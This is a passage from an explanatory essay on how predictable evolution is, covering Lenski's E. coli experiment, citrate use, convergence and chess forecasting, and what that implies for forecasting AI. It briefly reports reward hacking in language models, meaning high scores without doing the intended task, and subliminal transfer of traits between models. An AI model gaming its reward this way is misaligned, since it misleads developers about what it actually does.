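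*Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena, 2013) reports an even sharper difference between traits and genes in a plant virus. The researchers took 60 lineages that had adapted to different host plants and passed each through tobacco plants 15 times. By the end, a lineage's earlier ability to harm its hosts no longer predicted its present ability. The same was true of its ability to infect them, except on one of the four hosts.

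The viral genomes still differed according to their earlier hosts. Of the 94 mutations the lineages had acquired on those hosts, 68 were still present. The lineages also gained 113 new mutations on tobacco, only 10 of which occurred more than once. Sharing a host had made the lineages' effects on plants more similar, even though their genomes had become more different.

Earlier evolution sometimes has a more lasting effect. In *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023), Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues took ten of Tenaillon's heat-adapted clones and let their descendants evolve in the cold, at 19 degrees. Five clones had adapted to heat through RNA polymerase and five through *rho*. The researchers started six populations from each clone and twelve from the original ancestor, for a total of 72.

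After 1,000 generations, the surviving populations from the ten clones were on average 8 percent fitter in the cold than their own founders, and the gains did not differ significantly between the *rho* and polymerase groups. But the *rho* group was 6.4 percent fitter than the original ancestor, while the polymerase group was only 1.0 percent fitter. That gap remained significant after the team adjusted for each founder's fitness. The two groups also adapted to the cold through mutations in different sets of genes, unlike Kryazhimskiy's yeast.

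Seven of the 72 populations died out, including six that came from the two founders least fit in the cold. A forecast that every population would improve would have been wrong about these seven, and an average over the survivors would not show the error.

These experiments give mixed evidence on whether a forecaster can ignore history. Blount and colleagues suggest that populations converge less readily the longer they have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed. Batarseh and colleagues put more weight on particular interactions among genes. In their experiment, the less fit founders on the polymerase route tended to gain more, as diminishing returns would predict, but among the *rho* founders the fitter ones tended to gain more. With only five founders on each route, this is a weak test of the general rule.

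History can also make evolution more repeatable. Blount describes work by Yedid and Bell with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs with no previous history evolved towards many different end states, even in a very simple environment. As they built up a history, the range of possible outcomes narrowed. When Lenski's twelve populations evolve in the same way, some of the similarity may come from their shared ancestor, so bacteria with a different ancestor might not evolve that way.

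### The population that began to eat citrate

Lenski's flasks contain a second possible food, citrate, which was part of the standard growth medium long before the experiment began. The medium has about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell but cannot take it in when oxygen is present. Scientists had reported only one spontaneous mutant that could do so before Lenski's experiment produced another.

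In 1988 a forecaster could reasonably have argued that the bacteria would evolve to use the citrate. They ran out of glucose every day, citrate was plentiful, and they already had a gene for a protein that could bring it into the cell. Yet for about 31,000 generations no population evolved this ability. Then a few bacteria in one population began to grow weakly on citrate. By about generation 33,000 their descendants used it well, and the population had grown several times larger. None of the other eleven populations had done the same after 65,000 generations.

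Zachary Blount, then a student in Lenski's laboratory, considered two explanations. Citrate use might have needed only one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might also have needed earlier mutations that only this population had happened to accumulate. He could test these explanations by restarting evolution from the frozen samples. If a single rare mutation was enough, citrate users should evolve equally often from early and late samples, but if earlier mutations were necessary, they should evolve more often from late ones.

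In work published in 2008, Blount, Lenski and a colleague restarted the population from clones taken at 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only from clones from generation 20,000 or later. The team found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion from clones of the first 15,000 generations. If one ancestral cell in 2.8 trillion had been a citrate user, a sample of 8.4 trillion would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

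The replays suggest that earlier genetic changes had made citrate use more likely to evolve, but citrate users remained very rare even among the descendants of clones taken from later generations. Knowing the population's state at generation 20,000 would have improved a forecast, but the timing would still have depended heavily on chance.

Blount later sequenced 29 clones and found that the population had contained at least three lineages for more than 10,000 generations. Citrate use arose in one of them when a stretch of DNA was copied. The copy placed the transporter gene, which is normally silent in oxygen, beside a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. Further copies turned weak growth on citrate into strong growth. Some clones from each of the three lineages could evolve the ability in replays, which suggests that more than one earlier mutation had helped.

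The ability to use citrate also had to be useful when it appeared. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues asked why it took so long to evolve. Citrate use would have helped the original ancestor slightly, but early mutations that improved growth on glucose helped much more, so cells with those mutations would have outcompeted any citrate users. Adaptation to glucose then changed the cells in ways that made citrate use harmful.

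*Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes how some of the bacteria adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. This altered their metabolism so that using citrate became slightly helpful again. By then large improvements on glucose had become rare, so the weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

### How surprising was citrate use?

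Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich challenged this account in 2016. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and little or nothing else, which strongly favoured citrate use. They isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within 12 generations, and found the same kinds of mutation as in Lenski's flask. They concluded that citrate use was rare in the long experiment as an artefact of its conditions.

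Blount and colleagues reply that these mutants appeared only under prolonged, intense and focused selection. In Lenski's flasks, a weak citrate user had to compete every day with bacteria that grew very well on glucose. The new experiments did not recreate that competition, so they do not explain why early and late clones differed in the replays. But they undermine any suggestion that ordinary *E. coli* needs tens of thousands of generations of preparation to acquire the ability.

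The two sets of results are consistent once the conditions are part of the question. It was safe to forecast that *E. coli* would evolve to use citrate when its survival depended on citrate, but not when it could live on glucose instead. A forecaster in 1988 could easily have seen that the finished ability would be very valuable, but would also have needed to know how much the first, weak version would help cells in those flasks.

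The starting strain matters too. A later contribution to the dispute, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, explains that full use of citrate requires two transporters, one that brings citrate in while pushing out a smaller molecule, such as succinate, and another that recovers the succinate. K12, a common laboratory strain, makes the second transporter whenever succinate is present, but Lenski's B strain needs a mutation to do so. An estimate of how easily one strain evolves citrate use may therefore be wrong for the other.

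One success in twelve populations does not give a precise probability either. If each population had the same independent chance of success over the period, the result would be consistent with a chance anywhere from well under 1 percent to almost 40 percent.

### Replays in the wild

Laboratory flasks are simple and constant, so evolution may repeat itself less reliably outdoors. In *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* (2024), Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues tracked ten populations of a Californian stick insect for an average of 14 years each. Some of the insects are plain green, which hides them on a broad-leaved shrub, and others have a white stripe, which hides them on a shrub with needle-like leaves. Birds probably learn to look for whichever form is common, which gives the rare form an advantage.

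If so, the striped form should tend to decline after years when it is unusually common and recover after years when it is scarce. All ten populations showed this pattern. The level each population fluctuated around was also predictable, since the local mix of the two shrubs accounted for 93 percent of the differences between populations. The swings persisted because other influences kept pushing the populations away from balance. As with the thermostat, these disturbances were harder to predict than the correction.

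Both forms of the insect already existed, so selection only had to change their proportions. Nosil and colleagues also studied how new colour patterns arise genetically, and found that over longer periods the outcome depended on which mutations happened to occur, including large chromosomal rearrangements. They conclude that evolution is predictable when it acts on existing variation and harder to predict when it depends on new mutations.

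Threespine sticklebacks, small fish that colonised Canadian lakes from the sea, also show a repeated result that depends on an accident of history. In a few lakes they have split into two forms, one feeding near the bottom and the other in open water. Other lakes have similar conditions but only one form. Blount recounts the likely explanation that the sea flooded the two-form lakes a second time, 1,500 to 2,000 years after the first flood, and brought in new colonists. Anyone who knew about the second flood could have predicted the split much better than someone who knew only the present conditions.

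Differences that look like chance may also come from unmeasured conditions. Tobler and colleagues studied ten lineages of fish that had separately colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, a poison. They compared the activity of 11,390 genes in every pair of lineages and counted how many had shifted in the same way. Relatedness made no clear difference, although Blount and colleagues had suggested that close relatives repeat one another more often. Lineages from springs with similar climate and water chemistry resembled each other more. Knowing only that a spring contained hydrogen sulfide was not enough to predict gene activity well, and some of what looked like historical accident was a response to other features of the springs.

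### Dates, inventions and side effects

Gradual improvement in the function under selection is the result we can best predict from these experiments. The prediction requires a population that already performs the function to some degree, many possible mutations that would improve it, and conditions that keep favoring the improvement. Growth on glucose in Lenski's experiment met all three requirements from the first day. Fitness can then rise smoothly because, if one beneficial mutation fails to appear, others can raise it instead.

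Citrate use had no such substitutes. It depended on a particular rearrangement of DNA, in cells that other mutations had prepared, at a time when competition had eased. The fitness curve did not indicate when these conditions would coincide. A forecaster could have extended the curve from generation 20,000 to generation 50,000 with good accuracy and still missed the largest ecological change in the experiment.

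Another of the twelve populations had split by generation 6,000 into two types of bacteria that have lived together ever since. Blount describes one as better at growing on glucose and the other as better at surviving on what leaks out of dead cells once the glucose is gone. In several other flasks, different types have since come to coexist long-term, so a coarse forecast that bacteria would divide up the available food might have been fairly accurate. It is still unknown whether they usually divide it in the same way.

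Traits that selection does not act on are also hard to predict. After 2,000 generations on glucose, Lenski's populations had gained similar amounts of fitness on that sugar. Their changes in fitness on maltose and lactose, which were absent from the experiment, varied about a hundred times as much. Different mutations had raised fitness on glucose about equally but had different side effects on other sugars. The populations would have looked nearly the same if tested only on glucose.

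Side effects are sometimes more predictable. *Does adaption require a complex symphony* (Udekwu and Marx, 2026) discusses a study of evolved yeast strains whose growth in other environments was fairly predictable. The mutations that selection had favoured affected only a few processes that matter for fitness, so measurements in some environments helped predict growth in others. A forecaster can therefore sometimes extend a prediction beyond the selected function, but needs evidence that the same few processes affect both that function and the new one.

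## How far evidence from evolution carries over to AI

Lenski's twelve populations all descended from one clone, and Storz's 28 pairs of birds all inherited haemoglobin from a common ancestor. When relatives evolve the same trait, one reason may be that they started with similar genes. An AI system has none of those genes, so anyone using evolution as evidence about AI needs to know how much of the repetition depends on them.

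The philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, argue that the number of times a feature has evolved tells us little until we know why it keeps evolving. One of their examples is the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, which have separately evolved the same few body types on island after island, with each type suited to a particular habitat. Some researchers took this as evidence against Gould's view that a replay of life would turn out very differently. But the lizards are close relatives whose embryos develop in much the same way, which may make a few body types easy to evolve and others nearly impossible.

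Powell and Mariscal call such cases Gouldian repetition. In these cases, selection repeatedly produces the same result because it acts on the same inherited machinery, which could easily have been different. They call all other repetition true convergence. Gould expected close relatives to repeat one another, so a long list of Gouldian repetitions is not evidence against his view.

A Gouldian repetition can still support a forecast. Sticklebacks in isolated glacial lakes have repeatedly lost much of their pelvic armour because the same gene was switched off. It would be reasonable to expect the same of the next population that colonises such a lake, but the pattern is no evidence about an animal that lacks the gene.

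### Specificity, independence and scope

Powell and Mariscal propose three tests of how much a repeated feature reveals about evolution in general. One is specificity, which is how much detail the separate cases share. Blubber, for example, is more specific than insulation. A forecast that living things will find some way to keep a suitable temperature is almost certainly right, but it gives very little information.

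Cases are more independent the less they depend on shared developmental machinery. Distant relatives usually share less of it than close ones, but this is only a rough guide, since even insects and mammals both use a gene called *Pax-6* to start building their eyes. Powell and Mariscal still count camera-like eyes as some of the best evidence against Gould, because *Pax-6* does not seem to cause the particular features that make those eyes alike. The important question is therefore whether the shared machinery produced the similarity.

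Scope is how common the conditions necessary for an outcome are, and the rarest condition limits it. Insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, but this could happen only in a world with ants, which may be an accident of Earth's history. Plants evolved vessels for carrying water far fewer times than they evolved flowers suited to beetles. But the vessels are better evidence of what would happen elsewhere, because water behaves the same way everywhere and beetles may exist only on Earth.

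The streamlined body of fast swimmers does well on independence and scope. Sharks, dolphins and squid all have some version of it, and any large animal that swims fast has to deal with drag. But the feature is not very specific, and Powell and Mariscal think Gould would happily have accepted it. If we describe it more specifically, as the body of a dolphin, the examples all come from vertebrates and are much less independent.

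By these tests, Storz's bird study is good evidence about birds, but every bird started with haemoglobin that evolution could adjust. The study therefore supports a forecast about the next bird species to settle in the mountains much better than a forecast about octopuses, whose blood carries oxygen with a different protein.

### Selection pressures that might also act on AI

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, are more hopeful about using evolution to learn about AI. They imagine alien scientists who know nothing of our physics but have models of our animals and some of their evolutionary history. The aliens could infer something about how water flows from the similar bodies of sharks and dolphins. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that we are in a similar position with intelligence. We don't know the laws that govern it, but features that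 evolved many times may reveal selection pressures that also act on AI.

In Kulveit and Hadshar's account, a selection pressure pushes towards a feature, called the attractor, from a range of starting points, called the basin. For sharks and dolphins, the pressure is the need to swim fast without wasting energy, and the attractor is their body shape. A lineage enters the basin by hunting fish in a certain way. They say it also needs a backbone, since invertebrates in the same conditions do not develop that shape. But squid are spindle-shaped and have no backbone, so the size of the basin depends on how closely the shape has to match that of sharks and dolphins.

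Kulveit and Hadshar suggest several features whose causes might extend to AI. Many-celled life evolved at least 11 times, perhaps because cells that specialise can achieve more together, and a similar pressure might lead groups of AI systems to divide up work. Some form of higher intelligence evolved in primates, crows, whales and elephants, all of which are social. One hypothesis is that these animals became intelligent largely by competing to understand one another. Kulveit and Hadshar recommend finding out how wide a basin is by looking for the same feature in cultures, economies and technologies as well as in living things.

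Every convergent feature still depends on something that came before it. Trees have evolved many times, but only among vascular plants, which have internal tissue for carrying water and apparently evolved just once. A forecaster could have predicted trees with some confidence once vascular plants were spreading, but any earlier forecast would have had to predict the vascular tissue too.

Vascular tissue may not have been a lucky accident, even though it evolved only once. The first plants to have it may have spread so successfully that they kept it from evolving again, in which case every replay of evolution might produce vascular plants exactly once. Powell and Mariscal make a similar point about the light-sensitive cells in eyes, which may also have evolved only once. The case for an accident is stronger when we know that a feature needed some chance event, as the rise of mammals probably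 needed an asteroid impact.

The transformer, the neural network design behind most leading language models, raises the same problem. A team at Google introduced it in 2017, and other developers adopted it. We cannot infer from its success whether another team would have invented something similar if Google's had not.

Kulveit and Hadshar warn that their own approach may fail for advanced AI. Many arguments about AI risk assume that any sufficiently capable system will have coherent goals or seek power. Kulveit and Hadshar find it plausible that, for some of these properties, advanced AI lies outside the basin, or that the pressure toward the property is one of many and has a weak effect.

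A later essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives an example of agreement that holds only under certain conditions. Image classifiers and people usually agree about what is in an ordinary photograph, but a change that a person barely notices can make a classifier confidently label a picture of an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, changing those answers required alterations that people could recognise, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur. The classifiers agreed with people more closely only because the researchers had changed how the classifiers processed images. Tests on ordinary photographs would have overstated how similar the original classifiers were to people.

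### Are the leading AI models independent?

The capable language models that several companies now build separately are only partly like replays of evolution, because most are transformers trained on much of the same internet text. If they all develop some ability or flaw, other kinds of advanced AI may not. Their similarities are more like those among *Anolis* lizards on neighbouring islands, which are closely related, than those between sharks and dolphins, which are only distantly related.

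Mistakes can help reveal shared causes, because accurate models will agree on correct answers anyway. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture.

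More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Shared training text could explain this, but so could the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two people who had never met would agree more often than random guessers. The results show that the models' errors are not independent, but they don't show how much of the agreement comes from a shared origin.

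The same pattern appears when models predict real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It offers three possible causes: overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and similar architectures. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from four companies described the world's writing systems with the same distortions, and traced these to web text the models had all learned from. In Powell and Mariscal's terms, this text corresponds to inherited machinery.

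Different architectures sometimes learn similar representations because of a simple pattern in their training text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the lists of values that language models use to represent numbers. In every model they examined, including some that were not transformers, these values had patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same patterns appeared when they counted how often each number occurred in the training text.

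Architecture can also make models look alike before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured the similarity of models' internal activity on a scale from 0 to 1. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on average, while trained models scored 0.612. A high score between two trained models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing.

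Models can inherit traits more directly when developers train one model on another's outputs. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a student model picks up a teacher model's preference for a particular animal even after researchers remove every reference to the animal from the training data. Earlier work suggested that this might happen only if the two models began with the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it could also happen between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. Models with unrelated designs can therefore share a trait because one learned from the other, much as the antifreeze gene seems to have passed between fish species.

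Researchers can partly reconstruct the ancestry of language models from their behaviour. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree this way, without using release dates. The tree generally matched the models' real history, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

Some evidence points to convergence between less closely related systems. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes similar internal representations in networks trained on different image collections, with different objectives, or on images in one case and language in the other. The similarity grows as models get larger and better. Researchers have also found similarities between artificial networks and brains, but they dispute the extent. A similarity to brains would be especially good evidence of true convergence, because brains did not learn from the internet. It would be weaker evidence in a language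 model than in an image model, because people wrote the text that language models learn from.

Agreement between today's models is reasonable evidence for predicting what the next model of the same kind will do, just as past stickleback populations are for predicting the next one. This agreement is much weaker evidence about a system that has a different design and learns from something other than human text.

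### The analogy step by step

The argument from evolution to AI has two premises: training, like natural selection, favours whatever performs a function, and many internal arrangements can perform the same function. Its conclusion is that we can predict an AI system's function more easily than its mechanism.

The first premise has some mathematical support. In training by gradient descent, a computer repeatedly calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. The adjustment is Δθ = −η∇L, where θ is the weights, L is the error and η is the step size. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that a standard equation for evolution, which Russell Lande published in the 1970s, has the same form: Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄, where z̄ is the population's average traits, W̄ is its average fitness and G describes the inherited variation.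 Both processes move in the direction of immediate improvement.

Selection can move a population only in directions in which its members already vary, so a useful mutation may take a long time to appear, as it did before Lenski's bacteria could eat citrate. Gradient descent, by contrast, can adjust every weight at once, which should make steady improvement more reliable in AI than in evolution. But it does not guarantee that a model will acquire an ability that has no useful early stages.

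The search method may also change the side effects of training. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using a method inspired by evolution, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. It outperformed established versions of reinforcement learning, the usual method of training by reward, in several respects. For example, its models were less prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. So even if both methods can teach a model to do a task, a forecaster should not assume that the resulting models will behave alike in other ways.

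Reward hacking also shows that training favours a high score, which may differ from what developers want. Forecasters can therefore be more confident that a model will do well on its training measure than on related tasks, just as they could be more confident that Lenski's bacteria would do well on glucose than on other sugars.

The analogy is also weaker because AI has designers. Lenski kept his bacteria in the same conditions for decades, whereas AI developers change their training data, their objectives and sometimes the whole design. If they want a particular result and their first approach fails, they can try another, which makes the result more likely than it would be under blind selection. But they can also stop wanting that result, so a forecast about AI depends on what developers will keep trying to build, and evidence from evolution doesn't help predict that.

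Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tried to measure the advantage of having designers. From published experiments, he estimated that 13 percent of major changes to AI architectures were beneficial, compared with 1 to 6 percent of mutations in living things. The comparison is shaky because researchers choose which changes to test and publish. The 140 experiments that Spiro curated by hand also contained no beneficial changes, so the estimate depends on the much larger set that a language model extracted. Spiro also lists 14 features of AI architectures that different groups invented three to five times. These groups worked on different problems but, unlike unrelated species, could learn from one another's papers.

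The second premise, that many internal arrangements can perform the same function, holds at least in small networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One had evolved on a website where people choose which images to breed from, and the other had learned by gradient descent to copy the result. The evolved network had separate parts for meaningful features of the picture, while the trained network's structure was much more tangled. Both networks are far simpler than a language model.

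As with proteins, a more demanding task can leave fewer solutions. Fu and colleagues trained small models to add numbers. Two training methods led to the same internal patterns when the numbers were long enough that the models had to process them in chunks. When each number fitted into a single chunk, the patterns varied with the training method and the random starting point. Usama and Chang found that models' internal activity was more alike on arithmetic problems that most of the models solved. They think this is because few methods give the right answer, although they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

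Even if both premises are true, they do not show that an AI system is likely to acquire a given function. A function is at least as likely as any one mechanism for it because it is the broader description. If a system has a 10 percent chance of acquiring some ability, and there are five equally likely ways to acquire it, each way has a 2 percent chance. The ability is easier to predict than the mechanism, but a forecaster should still expect the system not to acquire it.

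Sometimes we can predict the method better than the result. A developer planning next year's language model may be almost certain that it will be a transformer trained by gradient descent, but unsure what it will be able to do. The same can happen inside a model. The number patterns in Fu and colleagues' study appeared in every model, but one type of network had not organised the numbers in a way that let a simple test tell odd from even, so the patterns were not a reliable sign of useful structure.

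### Evolution has no foresight

Natural selection cannot favour a mutation for what it will make possible later, though a harmful mutation may survive by luck. Gradient descent has no foresight either, because it adjusts the weights according to the present error. But it can produce a system that does plan ahead. Such a system could spend a week writing a program that is useless until the last day, because it predicts that the finished program will be worth the effort.

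Evolution's record is more direct evidence about mechanisms than about plans. It cannot show that an agent will find a way around an obstacle, or that an agent would fail where evolution did. Eleven of Lenski's populations never evolved to use the citrate around them, but an agent that understood the chemistry could have aimed to use it from the start.

However, planning does not make every result more predictable. Selection can work without foresight because it tests vast numbers of variants and discards the failures. An agent with only one chance to carry out a plan depends on understanding its situation correctly, and we cannot learn whether it does by counting how many lineages succeeded.

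Animal behaviour is the evidence from evolution that most resembles planning, but it gives only limited support to predictions based on goals alone. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that most animals are not strongly goal-directed. To predict what an animal will do, we usually need to know its instincts, habits and limitations as well as its goals. They tentatively suggest that this is because working out the best action takes a lot of information processing, which is often not worthwhile. It is unclear how much the need for this processing would limit an advanced AI.

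## Predicting that a stronger player wins without predicting its moves

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. None of its programmers could have beaten Kasparov on their own. If they could have predicted Deep Blue's move in every position, they could have beaten him by playing those moves. So to build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up the ability to predict its moves.

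*Vinge's Principle*, a page from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states the general rule that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a domain too complicated for perfect play. The rule is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and applies to prediction without a machine's help. One reader of the page correctly objects that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

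A weaker player can still make good guesses about some of a stronger player's moves. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky, who says he plays perhaps two games of chess a year, predicts that Kasparov is more likely to open with his king's pawn than with the pawn in front of his king's knight, and that he won't make a move that lets his opponent checkmate him on the next turn. Kasparov also probably won't leave his queen where an opponent can take it, but this prediction is less certain because a queen sacrifice may have a purpose that a weak player can't see.

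Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win without predicting his moves. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of where its actions will lead. Deep Blue's programmers were in this position too, since they knew the program was searching for winning moves. According to Arbital, so is an agent that designs its own successor. It has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do.

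### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose a weak player looks at each position in a game and writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue could make. The player can be honest even if the forecasts are vague. If there are 37 legal moves and the player has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, the player gives each a probability of 1 in 37.

Suppose that a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that the weak player assigns to Deep Blue's moves. If the player thinks Deep Blue has a 20 percent chance of moving a certain knight, RandomBlue moves that knight 20 percent of the time. In any position, the player therefore makes the same forecast for RandomBlue's next move as for Deep Blue's. But the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

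Yudkowsky's original example used Kasparov instead of Deep Blue. He points out that the random program would play even worse than he does, because he always makes the best move he can find, while the program makes that move only some of the time.

The difference adds up quickly over a game. Suppose that on each of 40 turns, the weak player gives a total probability of 5 percent to moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue has a reason to make one. RandomBlue will then make about two such moves per game, and only 13 percent of its games will have none. Most of those moves will be real blunders. Deep Blue may make such moves just as often, but it makes them because it has found something good about them.

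The weak player should therefore expect to win sooner when RandomBlue makes a move the player thought very unlikely, but should worry when Deep Blue makes one.

### Why the forecaster's limits matter

Strictly speaking, the weak player's beliefs are inconsistent. The probability of a whole game is the probability of its first move, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

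P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

Someone with unlimited computing power could do this multiplication for every possible game and add up the probabilities of the games that Deep Blue wins. The calculation would give the same answer for RandomBlue, because the move forecasts are the same. So anyone who could work out all the consequences of their own forecasts would have to expect the two programs to do equally well.

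No human can work through every possible game of chess, because there are far more of them than atoms in the observable universe. The weak player is confident in Deep Blue because of its record and how it chooses moves, but never works out what that confidence implies for the forecasts for each turn. Yudkowsky calls this a lack of logical omniscience. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from his and Soares's online supplement, explains that nobody knows all the consequences of the rules of chess, even though everyone knows the rules. A surprising move by a stronger player is evidence of a consequence that the weaker player had missed.

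The gap between the two programs shrinks as the forecaster gets better at chess. A stronger forecaster would understand more of Deep Blue's moves and give them higher probabilities, so RandomBlue would make good moves more often. If the forecaster could predict every move exactly, the two programs would play identically.

### Coins and pinball machines

Many unintelligent processes also have predictable outcomes despite unpredictable steps. A pinball bounces around unpredictably, but it eventually falls into the hole at the bottom. Nobody can predict the sequence of a thousand fair coin flips, but the number of heads will be between 450 and 550 more than 99 percent of the time. The chess forecast may therefore seem unremarkable.

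Unlike our prediction that Deep Blue will win, our prediction about the coin's total follows from our forecasts for each flip. If we replaced the coin with a random number generator that gave heads half the time, we would make the same prediction about the total. This also holds for the losing lottery ticket and for an ice cube melting in hot water, an example Quirk quotes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But if we replaced Deep Blue with a program that drew its moves from our own forecasts, we would predict that its opponent wins.

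But a system can fail the replacement test without being intelligent. If we replaced a thermostat with a device that switched the boiler on equally often but at random times, the room would no longer stay near 20 degrees, because the device would not respond to the temperature.

### Counting the options

A simple model illustrates how skill can make an agent's success predictable even when its choice of action is not. Suppose an agent has n options, each of which would work with probability q, and that as far as we know the options are independent. An agent that picks at random succeeds with probability q. An agent that knows which options work will fail only if none do, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

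With q = 0.1 and n = 50, the random chooser succeeds 10 percent of the time and the knowledgeable one 99.5 percent. We can't predict which option either will choose. On average five of the fifty options work, but we don't know which ones, so our best guess about the knowledgeable agent's choice has only about a 2 percent chance of being right.

Now suppose that the options share a bottleneck, a condition that they all require and that fails with probability b. For example, fifty plans for robbing a bank might all require money in the vault. If q is now the chance that an option works when the condition holds, the knowledgeable agent's chance of success becomes (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ). With b = 0.4, this can never exceed 60 percent, no matter how many options there are or how well the agent chooses among them.

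| Number of options | Random choice | Knows which options work | Knows which work, but with a 40% bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 39% |
| 50 | 10% | 99.5% | 60% |

We cannot find a shared bottleneck by estimating each option's chance of working separately. Suppose we correctly judge that each of fifty options has a 10 percent chance of working. If they are independent, a knowledgeable agent will almost certainly succeed. But if all fifty depend on the same unknown fact, so that either all of them work or none do, the agent's chance of success is only 10 percent, the same as with one option.

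A confident forecast of this kind therefore has four premises: we know the agent's goal, the agent is competent in this domain, it has many options, and no single bottleneck blocks them all.

### Chess without a queen

All four premises hold in an ordinary game between a person and a chess program. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* gives the program Stockfish 17 a rating of 3640, while a chess master needs 2200. Under the standard Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings and a draw counts as half a point. A master rated 1,440 points below Stockfish should therefore score about one point in 4,000 games. The formula is unreliable for such large differences, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win.

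But the same essay describes how a player rated about 1300, far below master level, beat a modern version of Stockfish that started without its queen. Stockfish lost partly because it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply well. It avoids a trap that a strong opponent would see through, even if the trap would catch almost any human. Stockfish is extremely competent at ordinary chess but much less so at rescuing a lost position against a weak player.

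Volunteers have trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for games in which it starts with fewer pieces. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in such games, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the stronger player often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances. The training made Leela much stronger in these games. According to *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person now needs to be close to the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against Leela when it starts without a queen.

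In the tournament, Leela played slow games without a rook, with 90 minutes for each player plus 30 seconds a move. Seventeen players, from strong amateurs to international masters, played 31 games at this handicap. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97 percent on the website Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with a computer's. Some players lost with accuracies above 90 percent.

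More time helped the humans. Leela played fast games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, estimates that playing slowly instead of quickly helped Leela's opponents by about 600 rating points.

In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over a series of fast games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86 percent in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won by 20 points to 14.

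A missing queen acts as a shared bottleneck. Leela starts these games in a position that is lost against good play, so it can win only if the human makes mistakes. Unlike the 40 percent in the made-up example, the chance of those mistakes can change. Leela can raise it by complicating the position, and more time on the clock lowers it. A forecaster who treats a bottleneck as a fixed limit needs to check that the agent cannot change it.

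No simple rule about skill and handicaps fits these results. Leela overcame a queen handicap, which someone who had beaten Stockfish with an extra queen might have thought no program could do. But Xiong's results show that skill does not overcome every handicap.

### Walls and solved games

Chess programs also misjudge some positions that beginners understand. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces has blocked every way in, so the other side's extra pieces can never break through. Stockfish may count the pieces and rate the position as winning for the side with more. It rates the position as a draw only when its search gets close to the point where a player can claim one, after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

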